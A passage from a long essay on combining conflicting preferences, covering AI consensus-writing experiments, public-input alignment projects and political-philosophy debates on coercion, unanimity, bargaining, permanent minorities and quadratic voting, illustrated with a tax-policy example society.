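A consensus filter can only select from statements that people have already written. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at DeepMind to write new ones. Training and testing involved 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 small groups. The questions included whether to raise taxes on the rich, tax sugary drinks and renationalise the railways, and 25 were about food taxes.

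Each group worked through a question as follows:

1. Every member wrote a short opinion.
2. The language model read the opinions and drafted 16 statements that the group might accept.
3. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft, based on that member's opinion.
4. A formula combined the predictions into one score per draft, and the draft with the highest score went to the group.
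5. Members rated the statement from 1 to 7.

Unlike the reward models in ordinary RLHF, this one kept people's preferences separate until the fourth step. The researchers could therefore choose how to combine them. They used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is a person's predicted agreement, and α sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the least satisfied people. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, which gives the same ranking as the utilitarian sum. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group, as under the worst-off rule. When α is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and W is the geometric mean.

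In the example society, Middle wins for every α. If there were instead 55 libertarians and 20 egalitarians, Low tax would win when α is below about two thirds, and Middle would win when it is higher. The choice of α can therefore determine whether a minority gets its worst outcome.

In Bakker and colleagues' experiment, however, changing the formula made no reliable difference to the average rating or to the rating of the least satisfied member. One likely reason is that a written statement, unlike the ministry's three fixed tax policies, can be reworded until most people find something in it to like, so the same draft may rank near the top under every formula.

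Participants preferred the model's statements to those of an untrained version more than 70 per cent of the time, and preferred the best of the model's statements to the best opinion from another member of their group 65 per cent of the time. The second comparison favours the model, because the members wrote their opinions to express their own views, not to win agreement.

Groups were divided on about half the questions they were asked. The model wrote a statement that every member agreed with at least somewhat on only 41 per cent of those questions, even though the groups had at most five members and the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke extreme views.

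The model used the opinions it read. When the researchers secretly left out a member's opinion, that person rated the resulting statement about half a point lower on the 7-point scale than members whose opinions were included. The "consensus" is therefore likely to omit a minority view that the model isn't given.

But a statement can include a view without adopting it. One group discussed whether to lower speed limits. One member wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wanted some reductions and better enforcement in built-up areas, and the third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speeding, including on fuel use. It acknowledged the first member's reasons but didn't propose the policy she wanted. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone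 could present such a statement as unanimous and hide a minority's dissent.

Michael Henry Tessler, who worked on that project, and colleagues later built a better-known AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024. It adds a round in which members criticise a draft before the system revises it. A libertarian could use that round to say that the draft had ignored her objection to compulsion. The effect of her criticism on the outcome would depend on how much weight it carried in the revision compared with everyone else's.

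### OpenAI's survey and a larger poll

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants did not propose principles or read the whole document.

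People agreed with this model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers, with help from a language model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

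Like the public constitution, this project focused on preferences that people shared. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and leaves disagreement among participants to future research. In a later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

Anthropic (2026) commissioned a much larger survey, of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, which asked people about AI but did not ask them to write rules for it. Fifteen per cent said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, which is a good reason for companies not to write the principles alone. But only slightly more, 20 per cent, trusted the federal government, so a finance ministry could not assume that people would trust it with the job either. Of the groups Anthropic mentions, people trusted independent experts most, at 43 per cent.

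### Whether public input leads to better decisions

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why anyone should prefer the public's principles to those of experts in ethics. They point out that constitutional AI doesn't settle this question, because it is only a way of building principles into a system, and those principles can come from a philosopher or from a vote.

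Nobody can show which moral principles are correct, or even that any are, so supporters of democratic alignment hope that a fair political process can justify an AI system's principles. They can defend such a process on the grounds that it produces good results or that it prevents illegitimate coercion.

One argument that asking the public gives better results is that people know what is good for them better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum reply that its supporters would have to show this and explain cases where people seem to vote against their own interests. The other argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that large groups can be much more reliable than their members. If 101 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time if each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about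 2 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance.

Real voters influence each other and may share the same mistakes. Experts could also vote among themselves and benefit from the same theorem. More seriously, the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that starts from doubt about whether there is one. The theorem might support a vote on whether a higher top tax rate would raise more money, but it helps far less in deciding whether taxing people for redistribution wrongs them.

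### Whether it prevents illegitimate coercion

Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers object to eating animals. On Steingrüber and Baum's account, the designers coerce the user if she has no reasonable way to get meat without the assistant, but not if she can easily use another one or go to a shop. This sense of coercion covers more than compelling someone by threat or force.

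For this to favour democratic alignment over rule by experts, its supporters need to defend four claims:

- An AI system's principles can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified without democratic approval.
- A democratic process can justify it.
- Experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

The first claim is doubtful for a chatbot with many competitors but easy to defend for the ministry. Residents can't choose another tax system without leaving the country, and the state will punish them if they don't pay. The coercion comes from the state, but the AI system's principles help determine what the state demands.

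The second claim involves a tension, because someone too unsure about morality to trust the experts must still be sure that coercion needs a justification. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people may be more certain of some moral claims than others, and this one is a good candidate for a claim they are more certain of. Most egalitarians and libertarians could accept it, since they disagree mainly about whether redistribution is a good enough justification for coercion.

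Experts could also reply to the fourth claim by weighting each moral theory by how likely they think it is to be true, then choosing the policy with the highest expected value. Suppose an expert gives the egalitarian view a 50 per cent chance of being right, the meritocratic view 30 per cent and the libertarian view 20 per cent, and uses the example society's scores for how good each policy is on each view. Middle then has an expected value of 6.9, High tax 6.2 and Low tax 3.5.

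The calculation is the same as the utilitarian sum, but with the expert's probabilities in place of the number of people who hold each view. If she shifts 10 percentage points of probability from the meritocratic view to the egalitarian one, High tax wins by 6.8 to 6.6. A libertarian could reasonably ask why her own taxes should depend on this expert's confidence.

### Who chooses the process

The third claim faces what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. A democratic process needs rules, such as one vote per person, and those rules rest on moral assumptions that some people may reject. Voting on the rules would also require rules, so somebody has to set the first ones without a mandate.

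In the 2023 exercise, Anthropic and its partner defined the relevant public as American adults who already knew something about AI. They also chose the platform, the starting statements and the number of ideas to accept. Anthropic published these decisions and admitted doubts about some of them. For example, it merged duplicate statements so that no idea would get extra weight, but recognised that keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better.

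The first decision is whether to use an AI system at all. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should have a say in this, as well as in the choice of training data and objectives. If people can vote only on which principles an AI system should follow, someone who thinks no AI system should help set taxes has no way to vote for that view.

Steingrüber and Baum also warn that principles everyone can accept may be too weak to guide a system. If so, someone has to add stronger ones, which brings back the threat of illegitimate coercion. The public constitution, for example, tells a model to respect both freedom and equality, and whoever decides what that means for a tax rate goes beyond anything the participants approved.

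These problems do not make expert rule the better option, because somebody has to choose the experts too. A company that writes its own constitution has in effect chosen itself. Steingrüber and Baum do not consider their objections decisive, and conclude that combining expert judgement with public input may work best in some settings, with safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable.

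A process also doesn't need everyone's approval to be legitimate. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure. People who lose an election usually accept that the winner may govern, although few of them agreed to the voting system. They have reason to accept the result if their votes counted equally and they can try again at the next election.

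The public constitution only partly meets this standard. Every participant could vote and propose statements on the same terms, but other Americans had no say, and nobody had a right to a second round. At OpenAI, the company's reviewers made the final decision. Both exercises are closer to consultations than elections.

Even a perfectly fair process might have authority over some questions and not others. A libertarian could accept losing a vote on how politely a chatbot should speak and still deny that any vote entitles the state to redistribute her earnings. An egalitarian could accept losing a vote on the top tax rate but reject a result that left poor people without food.

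## Requiring everyone's agreement, and the dispute over the default

A libertarian who says that no vote entitles the state to redistribute her earnings is claiming a veto. If everyone had one, no majority could impose a tax on people who had good reason to reject it. But a society that failed to agree would still have some default arrangement of taxes and property, and people who liked that default would have little reason to agree to anything else.

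### Gaus's argument for a smaller state

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (2010) that a kind of veto follows from treating people as free and equal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has natural authority over anyone else, so whoever wants to coerce people owes them a justification.
2. A law has authority only if every member of the public has conclusive reason to accept it as binding.
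3. To find out whether she has such a reason, each person compares the law with having no law on the subject. She judges the benefits by her own standards and counts the coercion as a cost.
4. People weigh that cost differently, and those who mind coercion most will think fewer laws are worth it.
5. Since a law needs everyone's acceptance, these people limit which laws qualify.
6. States with high taxes coerce more than states with low taxes, so the test favours a smaller state.

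People need not accept a law for the same reasons. An egalitarian might accept a tax because it helps the poor, and a libertarian because it pays for the police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* calls this the convergence view and contrasts it with the consensus view, which requires everyone to share the reasons or at least find them accessible.

According to *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism*, a critique of Gaus's later work, he gives the veto to a slightly idealised public, made up of people who hold their actual views but make no logical errors. If several laws pass the test, people can choose between them by a reasonable procedure such as a vote.

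In the 2010 essay, Gaus says that a wide range of liberal views pass the test, from classical liberalism to egalitarianism, but that socialism does not. He says the argument as a whole "tilts" towards the classical end, though he does not conclude that only a minimal state is legitimate. He also denies that having no law means chaos, because people could still coordinate by custom, but nobody could claim that a law obliged others to comply.

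### Which taxes qualify in the example society

Suppose having no agreed tax law is worth 1 to everyone in the example society. Libertarians score High tax at 0, and egalitarians score Low tax at 0. Middle is worth at least 2 to everyone, so it is the only policy that everyone prefers to having no agreed law.

If the libertarians think they could manage fairly well without a tax law, they might value that outcome at 3. They would then reject Middle too, and no option would qualify. Without a tax law, libertarians would get 3 and everyone else 1, for a total of 140, compared with 675 under Middle.

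The tilt towards a smaller state therefore depends on who minds the absence of a law least. Suppose having no law is worth 1 to libertarians and meritocrats but −1 to egalitarians, who fear what would happen to the poor. Middle and Low tax then both qualify. If instead having no law is worth −1 to libertarians, because nobody would protect their property, and 1 to the others, Middle and High tax qualify. Someone who hates state coercion may hate coercion by armed gangs even more, so minding coercion does not by itself make a person hard to satisfy.

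### Why the tax already in place survives

Gaus compares each law with having no law, so he gives an existing tax no special protection. A simpler unanimity rule does protect the current policy, because nobody can change it without everyone's consent. In the example society, every possible change from any starting policy makes some group worse off, and that group could block it.

| Tax in place | Who loses from a change |
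|---|---|
| High tax | Egalitarians lose 3 under Middle and 10 under Low tax |
| Middle | Meritocrats lose 6 and libertarians 2 under High tax; egalitarians lose 7 and meritocrats 5 under Low tax |
| Low tax | Libertarians lose 8 under Middle and 10 under High tax, where meritocrats also lose 1 |

All three policies stay in place. A libertarian might favour unanimity because it would stop a new tax, but it would also stop her from repealing an old one, so her view of the rule might change after a single election.

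She could reply that the two cases differ, because a new tax adds coercion and a repeal removes it. On that view, people need everyone's consent to start coercing but not to stop. This reply is closer to Gaus's position, and its success depends on whether a society with lower taxes contains less coercion.

### Whether enforcing property is coercion too

The American lawyer Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that it does not. He was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to keep the peace, enforce contracts and otherwise leave most people to deal with each other freely.

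Hale asked what a government does when it protects property. It forces everyone except the owner to leave the thing alone, even if they would have used it peacefully. He then considered a worker who owns nothing:

1. The worker must eat, but the law forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else, which is all the food there is.
2. He could grow some, but the law forbids him to farm land that he doesn't own.
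3. He could make goods to sell, but he would need machinery, and that has owners too.
4. He therefore works for an employer, on terms he accepts in order to avoid starving.

Hale concluded that the law of property coerces the worker into the job. The worker can in turn withhold his labour, and Hale called the higher wages he gets that way coercive as well. He did not mean this as a criticism. He thought people deny that ordinary bargaining is coercive only because the word sounds like an accusation. If he is right, moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union changes who can use the constraint that the state enforces, but not how much of it there is.

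*Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* applies a similar argument, from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, to redistribution. One man owns two houses, one in town and one in the country, and another man is homeless. If the state gives the town house to the homeless man, it threatens to punish the owner for refusing to hand it over and the homeless man for trying to take the country house. If the state leaves both houses with the owner, it makes two threats against the homeless man, one for each house. The paper adds that being kept out of something matters less to people who have other options, just as a ban from the city's buses matters less to someone with a car. A concern about coercion might therefore favour shifting some coercion from the poor to the rich.

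Murphy and Nagel deny that pay before tax has any special moral status. They add that it depends on courts, contracts and police that taxes pay for, so on their view it is a poor candidate for the default. Murphy still sees some use for the idea of coercion. In Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007), he accepts that the economic case for markets depends on this idea, since the claim that exchange benefits both sides is plausible only for free exchange.

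### Replies from Gaus's side

Gaus had several reasons for thinking that high taxes still involve more coercion. He argued that more people evade them, so the state has to threaten and punish more. *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* answers that the evidence is mixed, that some comparisons between countries find less evasion where taxes are higher, and that countries such as Denmark and Sweden collect high taxes without harsh enforcement. Gaus also argued that a high tax makes many ways of earning a living so costly that it effectively closes them off, but the homeless man can object that property rules effectively close off options for him too.

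Gaus's more important reply is that people would accept private property before they considered any particular tax. People who disagree about how to live have a strong reason to want property, because it gives each of them an area where they can decide for themselves without first winning an argument. They would then judge other laws on the assumption that what someone owns is protected, and only taking it would need further justification. We already think about our bodies this way, since hardly anyone thinks a state that stops people from stealing kidneys is as coercive as one that redistributes them.

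According to the critique, people do need some property for this purpose, but the argument doesn't show how much. A right to a home and personal belongings would also give people an area of their own, and heavy taxes on large fortunes could leave that right intact. If redistribution gives poor people more control over their lives, it might even be a better way of dividing authority. Anyone who rules this out on the grounds that people already own their full earnings is assuming what the argument was meant to prove.

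*Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, uses the kidney example against Hale. By his reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it. If every arrangement is coercive, calling one coercive doesn't help us decide which to worry about. The article accepts that property is coercive but says that this matters more in some cases than in others. A worker in a town with only one employer has few alternatives and a lot at stake, and so has much more to fear than a worker with many possible employers and a decent safety net.

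This seems a better way to compare tax systems than counting threats or treating all property as free of coercion. A libertarian can use it to argue that a competitive market coerces people less seriously than a command economy does. An egalitarian can use it to argue that the safety net, and the taxes that pay for it, are part of what makes the market acceptable. They could still disagree about how large the safety net should be, and neither would get a default that everyone has to accept.

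### One decision or two

Even if people agreed about what counts as coercion, they would have to decide which laws to test together. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister 2011) shows that this choice can determine whether redistribution is allowed. Suppose everyone would rather have property rights than not, but some people reject taxes for redistribution. If the public tests these two policies separately, property rights pass and redistributive taxes fail. If it tests complete systems, it compares property with redistribution, property without it, and no property rights. Everyone prefers either of the first two systems to the third, so both pass, and a vote can then choose redistribution.

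The second method would help egalitarians, but it would justify too much. A government could bundle opera subsidies with property rights and claim that everyone accepts the package, since nobody would give up property rights to avoid the subsidies. Lister makes the same point about abortion. Someone might reject an abortion ban on its own but still prefer a law against murder that covers abortion to no law against murder.

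Gaus proposed treating two issues as separate only if every reasonable person does. This test keeps opera and property apart but may tie redistribution to property, because a reasonable person could think that property rights are acceptable only if the poor get something in return. Lister argues that the test leads to strange results. If a far-left citizen can reasonably prefer no property rights to property rights without redistribution, then property without redistribution fails. If a far-right citizen can also reasonably prefer no property rights to property with redistribution, then that system fails too, and no system of property rights passes. If neither view is reasonable, and the rest of the public can judge the two issues separately, only property without redistribution passes.

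A stricter test requires everyone to prefer a law to every less coercive alternative, not just to no law. In the version of the example where egalitarians value having no law at −1 and the others value it at 1, Middle and Low tax both passed the original test. If Low tax is less coercive than Middle, Middle fails the stricter test because libertarians prefer Low tax. Lister observes that the more finely people measure coercion, the closer the most libertarian reasonable citizen comes to being a dictator.

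Gaus rejected this stricter test. He pointed out that someone may think coercion brings benefits only above a certain level, so her support for the stronger law does not commit her to the weaker one. Lister replies that if she thinks the weaker law is worse than nothing, it fails the test anyway. If she thinks it is better than nothing, it is fair to ask why the extra coercion in the stronger law should be exempt from scrutiny.

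### Excluding disputed reasons instead of disputed laws

Lister prefers to apply the demand for agreement to the reasons behind a law. If reasonable people reject a reason, legislators have to leave it out of their deliberations. They can then vote based on the remaining reasons, even if they weigh them differently. Lister's default is to exclude a disputed reason, whereas Gaus's default for a disputed law is to have no law.

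This would let the finance ministry propose a tax. The ministry could use its system to argue that a higher rate would reduce child poverty or that a lower one would create jobs, since egalitarians and libertarians both recognise these as reasons. It could not use the system to argue that God gave the earth to everyone in common. Lister expects the rule to exclude some strongly egalitarian views and some strongly inegalitarian ones. He admits it would also let the state promote some ideas of the good life, which many liberals want to prevent.

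The libertarian is likely to feel cheated. Others reject her strongest reason, that taxing people for redistribution wrongs them, so it might not count. If the ministry excluded all three fairness views in the example society and counted only what people want for their own lives, High tax would win, as it did under Dworkin's filter. Gaus's side objects that she would have to obey a law that she has conclusive reason to think worse than no law, just because other people gave acceptable reasons for it.

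Some critics reject the demand for universal agreement altogether. Shadd (2014), in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, imagines an objector inspired by the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin and argues that reasonable people vary so much that no law would satisfy them all. People also disagree about whether universal agreement should be required, so the requirement may fail its own test. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public* finds that the philosopher Steven Wall's version of this objection presents a real dilemma when it refers to actual citizens instead of idealised ones, but defends a response.

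Eric Mack raises a libertarian objection in Cato Unbound's *Final Words (for now) on Liberalism, Reason, and Authority* (2011). He argues that force can be justified without the agreement of the person it is used against. A woman who fights off an attacker doesn't have to find a justification in the attacker's values. If people have a right to their earnings, they can likewise defend it whether or not egalitarians accept that right. Mack also points out, in Cato Unbound's *Peter Pan Strikes Back* (2011), that on Gaus's approach classical liberals cannot show that theirs is the only reasonable view. An egalitarian who believes that the hungry have a right to food can use Mack's argument about force to defend that right against libertarians who reject it.

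### Nearly everyone instead of everyone

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only if nearly everyone agreed. He wanted to avoid forcing people to pay for things they did not think worth the money.

Suppose a bridge costs 900 dollars and is worth 600 to Ines, 300 to Jon and 200 to Kim. If each pays 300, Kim loses 100 and votes against it. If they pay 500, 250 and 150, all three gain. Whenever a project is worth more than it costs, the cost can be divided so that everyone gains, provided people are honest about what the project is worth to them. Wicksell favored near-unanimity over complete unanimity because a single holdout could otherwise block a project or demand a payment for agreeing.

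Redistribution is different because the state cannot compensate the person it takes money from without undoing the transfer. Wicksell recognised this and said that his rule assumed a just distribution of property. He did not expect people to consent to losing holdings that were unjust. Egalitarians and libertarians disagree about whether the existing distribution is just, so his rule cannot settle their dispute.

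In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how large a majority a person should want group decisions to require if she doesn't yet know which side she will be on. Others can easily impose losses on her if few people have to agree, but requiring more people to agree makes negotiations longer and lets holdouts demand more.

In an invented example, n is the number of people out of 100 who must agree, the expected loss from other people's decisions is (100 − n)²/100, and the cost of reaching a decision is n²/300. The total is 32.7 under a simple majority of 51 and 33.3 under unanimity, but it is lowest, at 25, when 75 people must agree. If software cut the cost of negotiation to a third, the best threshold would rise to 90. Making negotiation cheaper is one of the more practical ways AI systems could help minorities, though it would do little for groups that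 have nothing to trade.

The calculation includes the losses from laws that pass but not from laws that fail. When a minority blocks a benefit, a person who needs it also loses, perhaps more than the taxpayer would have. Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that someone who minds both kinds of loss equally, and is as likely to want a law as to oppose it, should choose a simple majority. Libertarians would reject the assumption that both kinds of loss are equally bad because, in their view, only the laws that pass coerce anyone. Hale would have replied that existing laws already coerce people.

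With a threshold of 75, the example society would keep High tax or Middle if it already had either, but it would replace Low tax with Middle, which 80 people prefer. If there were 55 libertarians and 20 egalitarians, the society would keep Low tax or Middle and replace High tax. A near-unanimity rule can therefore move a society away from the minority's favourite policy, but it leaves the majority's favourite in place.

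### Bargaining from a fallback

If everyone has to agree, people may negotiate a policy that none of them would have proposed. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash described a solution to such negotiations that depends on what each side gets if the talks fail.

Suppose two sides are negotiating over the share t of some income that will go in tax. The outcome is worth t to the side that wants the tax and 1 − t to the side that opposes it. Their fallbacks are worth d and e. An agreement gives them gains of t − d and 1 − t − e, and Nash's solution is the value of t that makes the product of these gains as large as possible:

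(t − d)(1 − t − e)

When t rises slightly, the product grows in proportion to the second gain and shrinks in proportion to the first, so it is largest when the two gains are equal, at t = (1 + d − e)/2. Each side then gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks. The table shows some results. Its last two rows are invented examples that illustrate the dispute between Hale and his opponents.

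| Situation if talks fail | d | e | Agreed tax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides get nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The opponents of the tax do better | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The state enforces property but collects no tax | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The state enforces neither property nor tax | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

All four rows give the two sides equal weight. If the side that wants the tax had three quarters of the weight, it would get three quarters of what is left over, and the agreed share in the second row would rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

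The method has an advantage over adding up utilities because nobody has to decide how strongly a libertarian feels compared with an egalitarian. If opponents of the tax felt four times as strongly about every outcome, including their fallback, the product would be four times as large for every value of t, so the agreed share would stay the same.

But people with bad fallbacks get bad agreements, even if the fallback is unjust. Each side also gains by improving its fallback. If both fallbacks start at 0 and the opponents of the tax find a way to move money abroad that is worth 0.4 to them, the agreed share falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Hale similarly described wages, rent and profit as the price people pay each other for not withholding what they control.

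Bargaining can also find agreements that testing fixed proposals would miss. When the libertarians in the example society valued having no law at 3 and everyone else valued it at 1, none of the three taxes qualified. A lottery with a 75 per cent chance of Middle and a 25 per cent chance of Low tax would be worth 5.25 to egalitarians, 8.75 to meritocrats and 4 to libertarians, so all three groups would prefer it to no law. This gives libertarians a reason to overstate the value they place on having no law. If no law is really worth only 1 to them, they would accept Middle, which is worth 2, but they might get the lottery instead by claiming that no law is worth 3.

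### A system that does nothing without consent

Even if a powerful AI system is told to do only what everyone has agreed to, somebody still has to tell it what counts as doing nothing about a tax. A developer might hope that such a rule would keep the system out of politics. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would act only where people's considered wishes agree, relies on a similar idea.

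Doing nothing when people disagree could mean keeping last year's law. Suppose a higher rate applies to income above 50,000 dollars, and prices and wages both rise by 10 per cent. Someone who earned 48,000 dollars now earns 52,800 and pays the higher rate on part of it, although her pay buys no more than before. Taxes have gone up without anyone changing the law. If the system raised the threshold to prevent this, it would be changing the law without everyone's consent. Doing nothing could also mean letting the law lapse. Income tax in Britain expires every year unless Parliament renews it, so the tax would end if the system waited for everyone to agree to renew it.

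The effect of the instruction also depends on how much power the system has. If the ministry's system only drafts proposals and refuses to draft a disputed one, officials can write it themselves and the legislature can pass it by majority vote. The default is then ordinary politics, so the libertarians gain no veto. If the system controls the tax itself, the instruction gives a veto to everyone who benefits from the current arrangement, libertarians under Low tax or egalitarians under High tax.

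The system would also need a rule for whether consent means what people say or what they have reason to accept. Under Gaus's test, which concerns reasons, the system could conclude that a libertarian has conclusive reason to accept Middle even while she refuses it. She would then lose much of the protection that made a veto attractive to her. If the system relied on what people say instead, they could hold out or bluff, which is the problem that led Wicksell to settle for near-unanimity. Where the policy allows it, exempting objectors would at least let them avoid the policy without blocking it for everyone else.

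There is still a reasonable case for making a powerful system leave existing laws alone unless people agree to change them. People have planned their lives around those laws, and the system's mistakes may be hard to reverse. These reasons apply equally to a high-tax society and a low-tax one. They do not show that either society's distribution of property is fair, or that people who want to change it should need more votes than people who want to keep it.

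## Protecting a permanent minority: rights, stored votes, exemptions and exit

Most people who lose a vote need less protection than a veto. They usually accept losing because they expect to win at other times. A permanent minority can't expect that, because its preferences differ from the majority's on most shared decisions and so it usually loses. Several measures can protect such a group without letting it block everything, but they suit some minorities much better than others.

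### Losing once and losing every time

Suppose the example society holds ten votes, on matters such as pensions, drug laws and military service, and every vote ends 55 to 45. If different people lose each time, a typical member loses four or five votes. If the 55 egalitarians always vote together and everyone else votes against them, the same 45 people lose all ten. The tallies are the same either way, so a system that learned only from them could not detect a permanent minority.

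The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes the problem of permanent minorities from the tyranny of the majority. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well but use only its own idea of good treatment. For example, an egalitarian majority might give libertarians generous state pensions they would rather not have, or a libertarian majority might give egalitarians tax cuts they consider unjust. The entry's real-world example is indigenous peoples in developed societies.

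The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) that a democracy loses some of its authority over people who always lose. He reasons that because people disagree about justice, no society can satisfy everyone's idea of equal treatment. A society can still treat people as equals in ways that everyone can see, which he calls public equality. One way is to give each person an equal say in shared decisions, and this is the source of democracy's authority. People also have an interest in correcting other people's biases and in living in a society that makes sense to them. When one group never gets its way, everyone can see that the society is setting back the group's interests, and the equal say no longer shows equal treatment.

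Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, ask what a permanent minority can complain about. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who vote repeatedly on white supremacy, always along racial lines. The black voters never get what they want, the resulting policies oppress them, and as a group they never decide anything. Showing that each black voter has less power than each white voter is harder, because no single voter of either race could have changed the result.

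Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, thinks each member of a permanent minority does have less power. On his view, a person gains power when many others are disposed to vote her way, even if she has no influence over them. Ingham and Kolodny answer with the example of a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather. If they are right, giving everyone an equal vote cannot solve the problem, because the minority in their voting example already has equal votes.

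If a million supporters of white supremacy lost every vote instead, their preferences would be just as frustrated, but few people would think they deserved protection. Frustration alone therefore seems too weak a complaint. Much depends on what the majority does to the losers, and egalitarians and libertarians disagree about that. Christiano's argument is more useful to the finance ministry than a test of oppression would be, because the ministry can apply it to either group without first deciding who is right about tax.

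### Rights that remove questions from the vote

*When Should the Majority Rule?*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, lists many devices that limit majorities, including constitutional protection of civil liberties and property, courts that can review laws, federalism and protected status for minority groups. Constitutional protection and court review each take some decisions away from the majority altogether.

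Some rights are easy to justify to a majority because democracy depends on them. A vote to silence libertarians or take away their vote would make later votes less democratic. But this argument covers only rights that the democratic process needs, so it does not protect art with no political content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and it gives little guidance on tax rates. A stronger limit comes from a common reading of John Locke, in which people have natural property rights that democratic laws must respect.

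Christiano gives a different list, saying that public equality requires democratic rights, freedom of conscience, association and expression, privacy, and a minimum of economic resources. He thinks the list can't grow much longer, because further principles would be too controversial to show everyone that they are equals. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider still worried that courts would end up enforcing a sectarian ideal. Christiano replied that the ideal is minimal and that advanced liberal democracies broadly agree on it. Libertarians have reason to doubt this, since the list includes an economic minimum that somebody must pay for but no right to keep what one earns.

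These rights can conflict. Suppose 20 people earn 100 each and 80 people earn 40 each, and nobody changes how much they work. If everyone has a constitutional right to an income of at least 45, the state needs 80 × 5 = 400, a fifth of what the 20 earn. If everyone also has a right to keep at least nine tenths of their earnings, the state can collect only 200 from the 20, which would bring the others up to 42.5, so no tax law can respect both rights.

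Neither right would give its supporters everything they want. With the guaranteed minimum alone, the lower earners would have 45 and the higher earners 80, and an egalitarian minority could still lose every vote about the remaining gap. With the cap alone, a libertarian minority would still have to pay up to a tenth of its income. A constitution also tends to outlast the balance of opinion that existed when it was written. If libertarians became the majority, they could already win their preferred policy by voting, and a right to property would protect that policy against the minority.

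Christiano accepts that courts may strike down laws that violate public equality, but only if they do so reliably and let other laws stand. He is not sure that American courts meet this standard. A learning system that enforced rights would have to meet it too. It would have to treat the rights as fixed limits, whatever people preferred, and recognise violations that nobody had pointed out, such as inflation eroding the guaranteed income.

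### Votes that register how much people care

Rights protect a minority only on subjects listed in advance. Quadratic voting lets a minority win on any subject if it cares sufficiently more than the majority. People buy votes with credits, and the cost is the square of the number of votes they buy, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

The square makes the number of votes reflect the strength of the preference. When a person already has x votes, she can add a little more voting power at a rate of about 2x credits per vote. If she thinks each extra vote improves her side's chances by the same small amount, she will keep buying until the rate reaches what that improvement is worth to her. Someone who cares five times as much will accept a rate five times as high, and so will buy five times as many votes.

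If 80 people each put a weight of 1 on keeping a tax and 20 people each put a weight of 5 on repealing it, the 20 win by 100 to 80. They would lose by 80 to 60 if they each put a weight of only 3 on repeal. The calculation is the same for 20 egalitarians who want to introduce a tax that 80 libertarians mildly oppose.

In the original version, people pay for votes with money, which favours the rich. Suppose the 20 care no more than anyone else but have five times the income, so that a dollar matters only a fifth as much to them. They will each keep buying until their last vote costs five times as much as other people's last vote. That gives them five times as many votes each, and they again win by 100 to 80. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, note that such payments tie people's influence over shared decisions to their economic power. In a vote on redistribution,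 this is as circular as letting the market decide, because the existing distribution of money helps determine whether it should change.

Equal budgets of artificial credits, which people can spend only on votes, remove this advantage. However, a person with a fixed budget can show that she cares more about tax than about schools, but not that she cares more about everything than her neighbour does. If tax were the only subject, everyone would spend their whole budget on it and the 80 would win easily.

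The minority then depends on the majority spending most of its credits on other subjects. With 100 credits each, 20 libertarians who spend everything on tax get 10 votes each, or 200 in total. If the other 80 people spread their credits evenly over 16 subjects, they get 2.5 votes each on tax, also 200 in total. The libertarians win only if the majority spreads its credits over more than 16 subjects.

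How well stored votes protect a minority depends heavily on how the agenda is divided. If the majority splits the tax law into 20 separate bills and the libertarians oppose them all equally, each libertarian has only about 2.2 votes per bill. People who object to state coercion in general are especially disadvantaged because they have many laws to oppose. An egalitarian minority with several separate aims would have the same difficulty.

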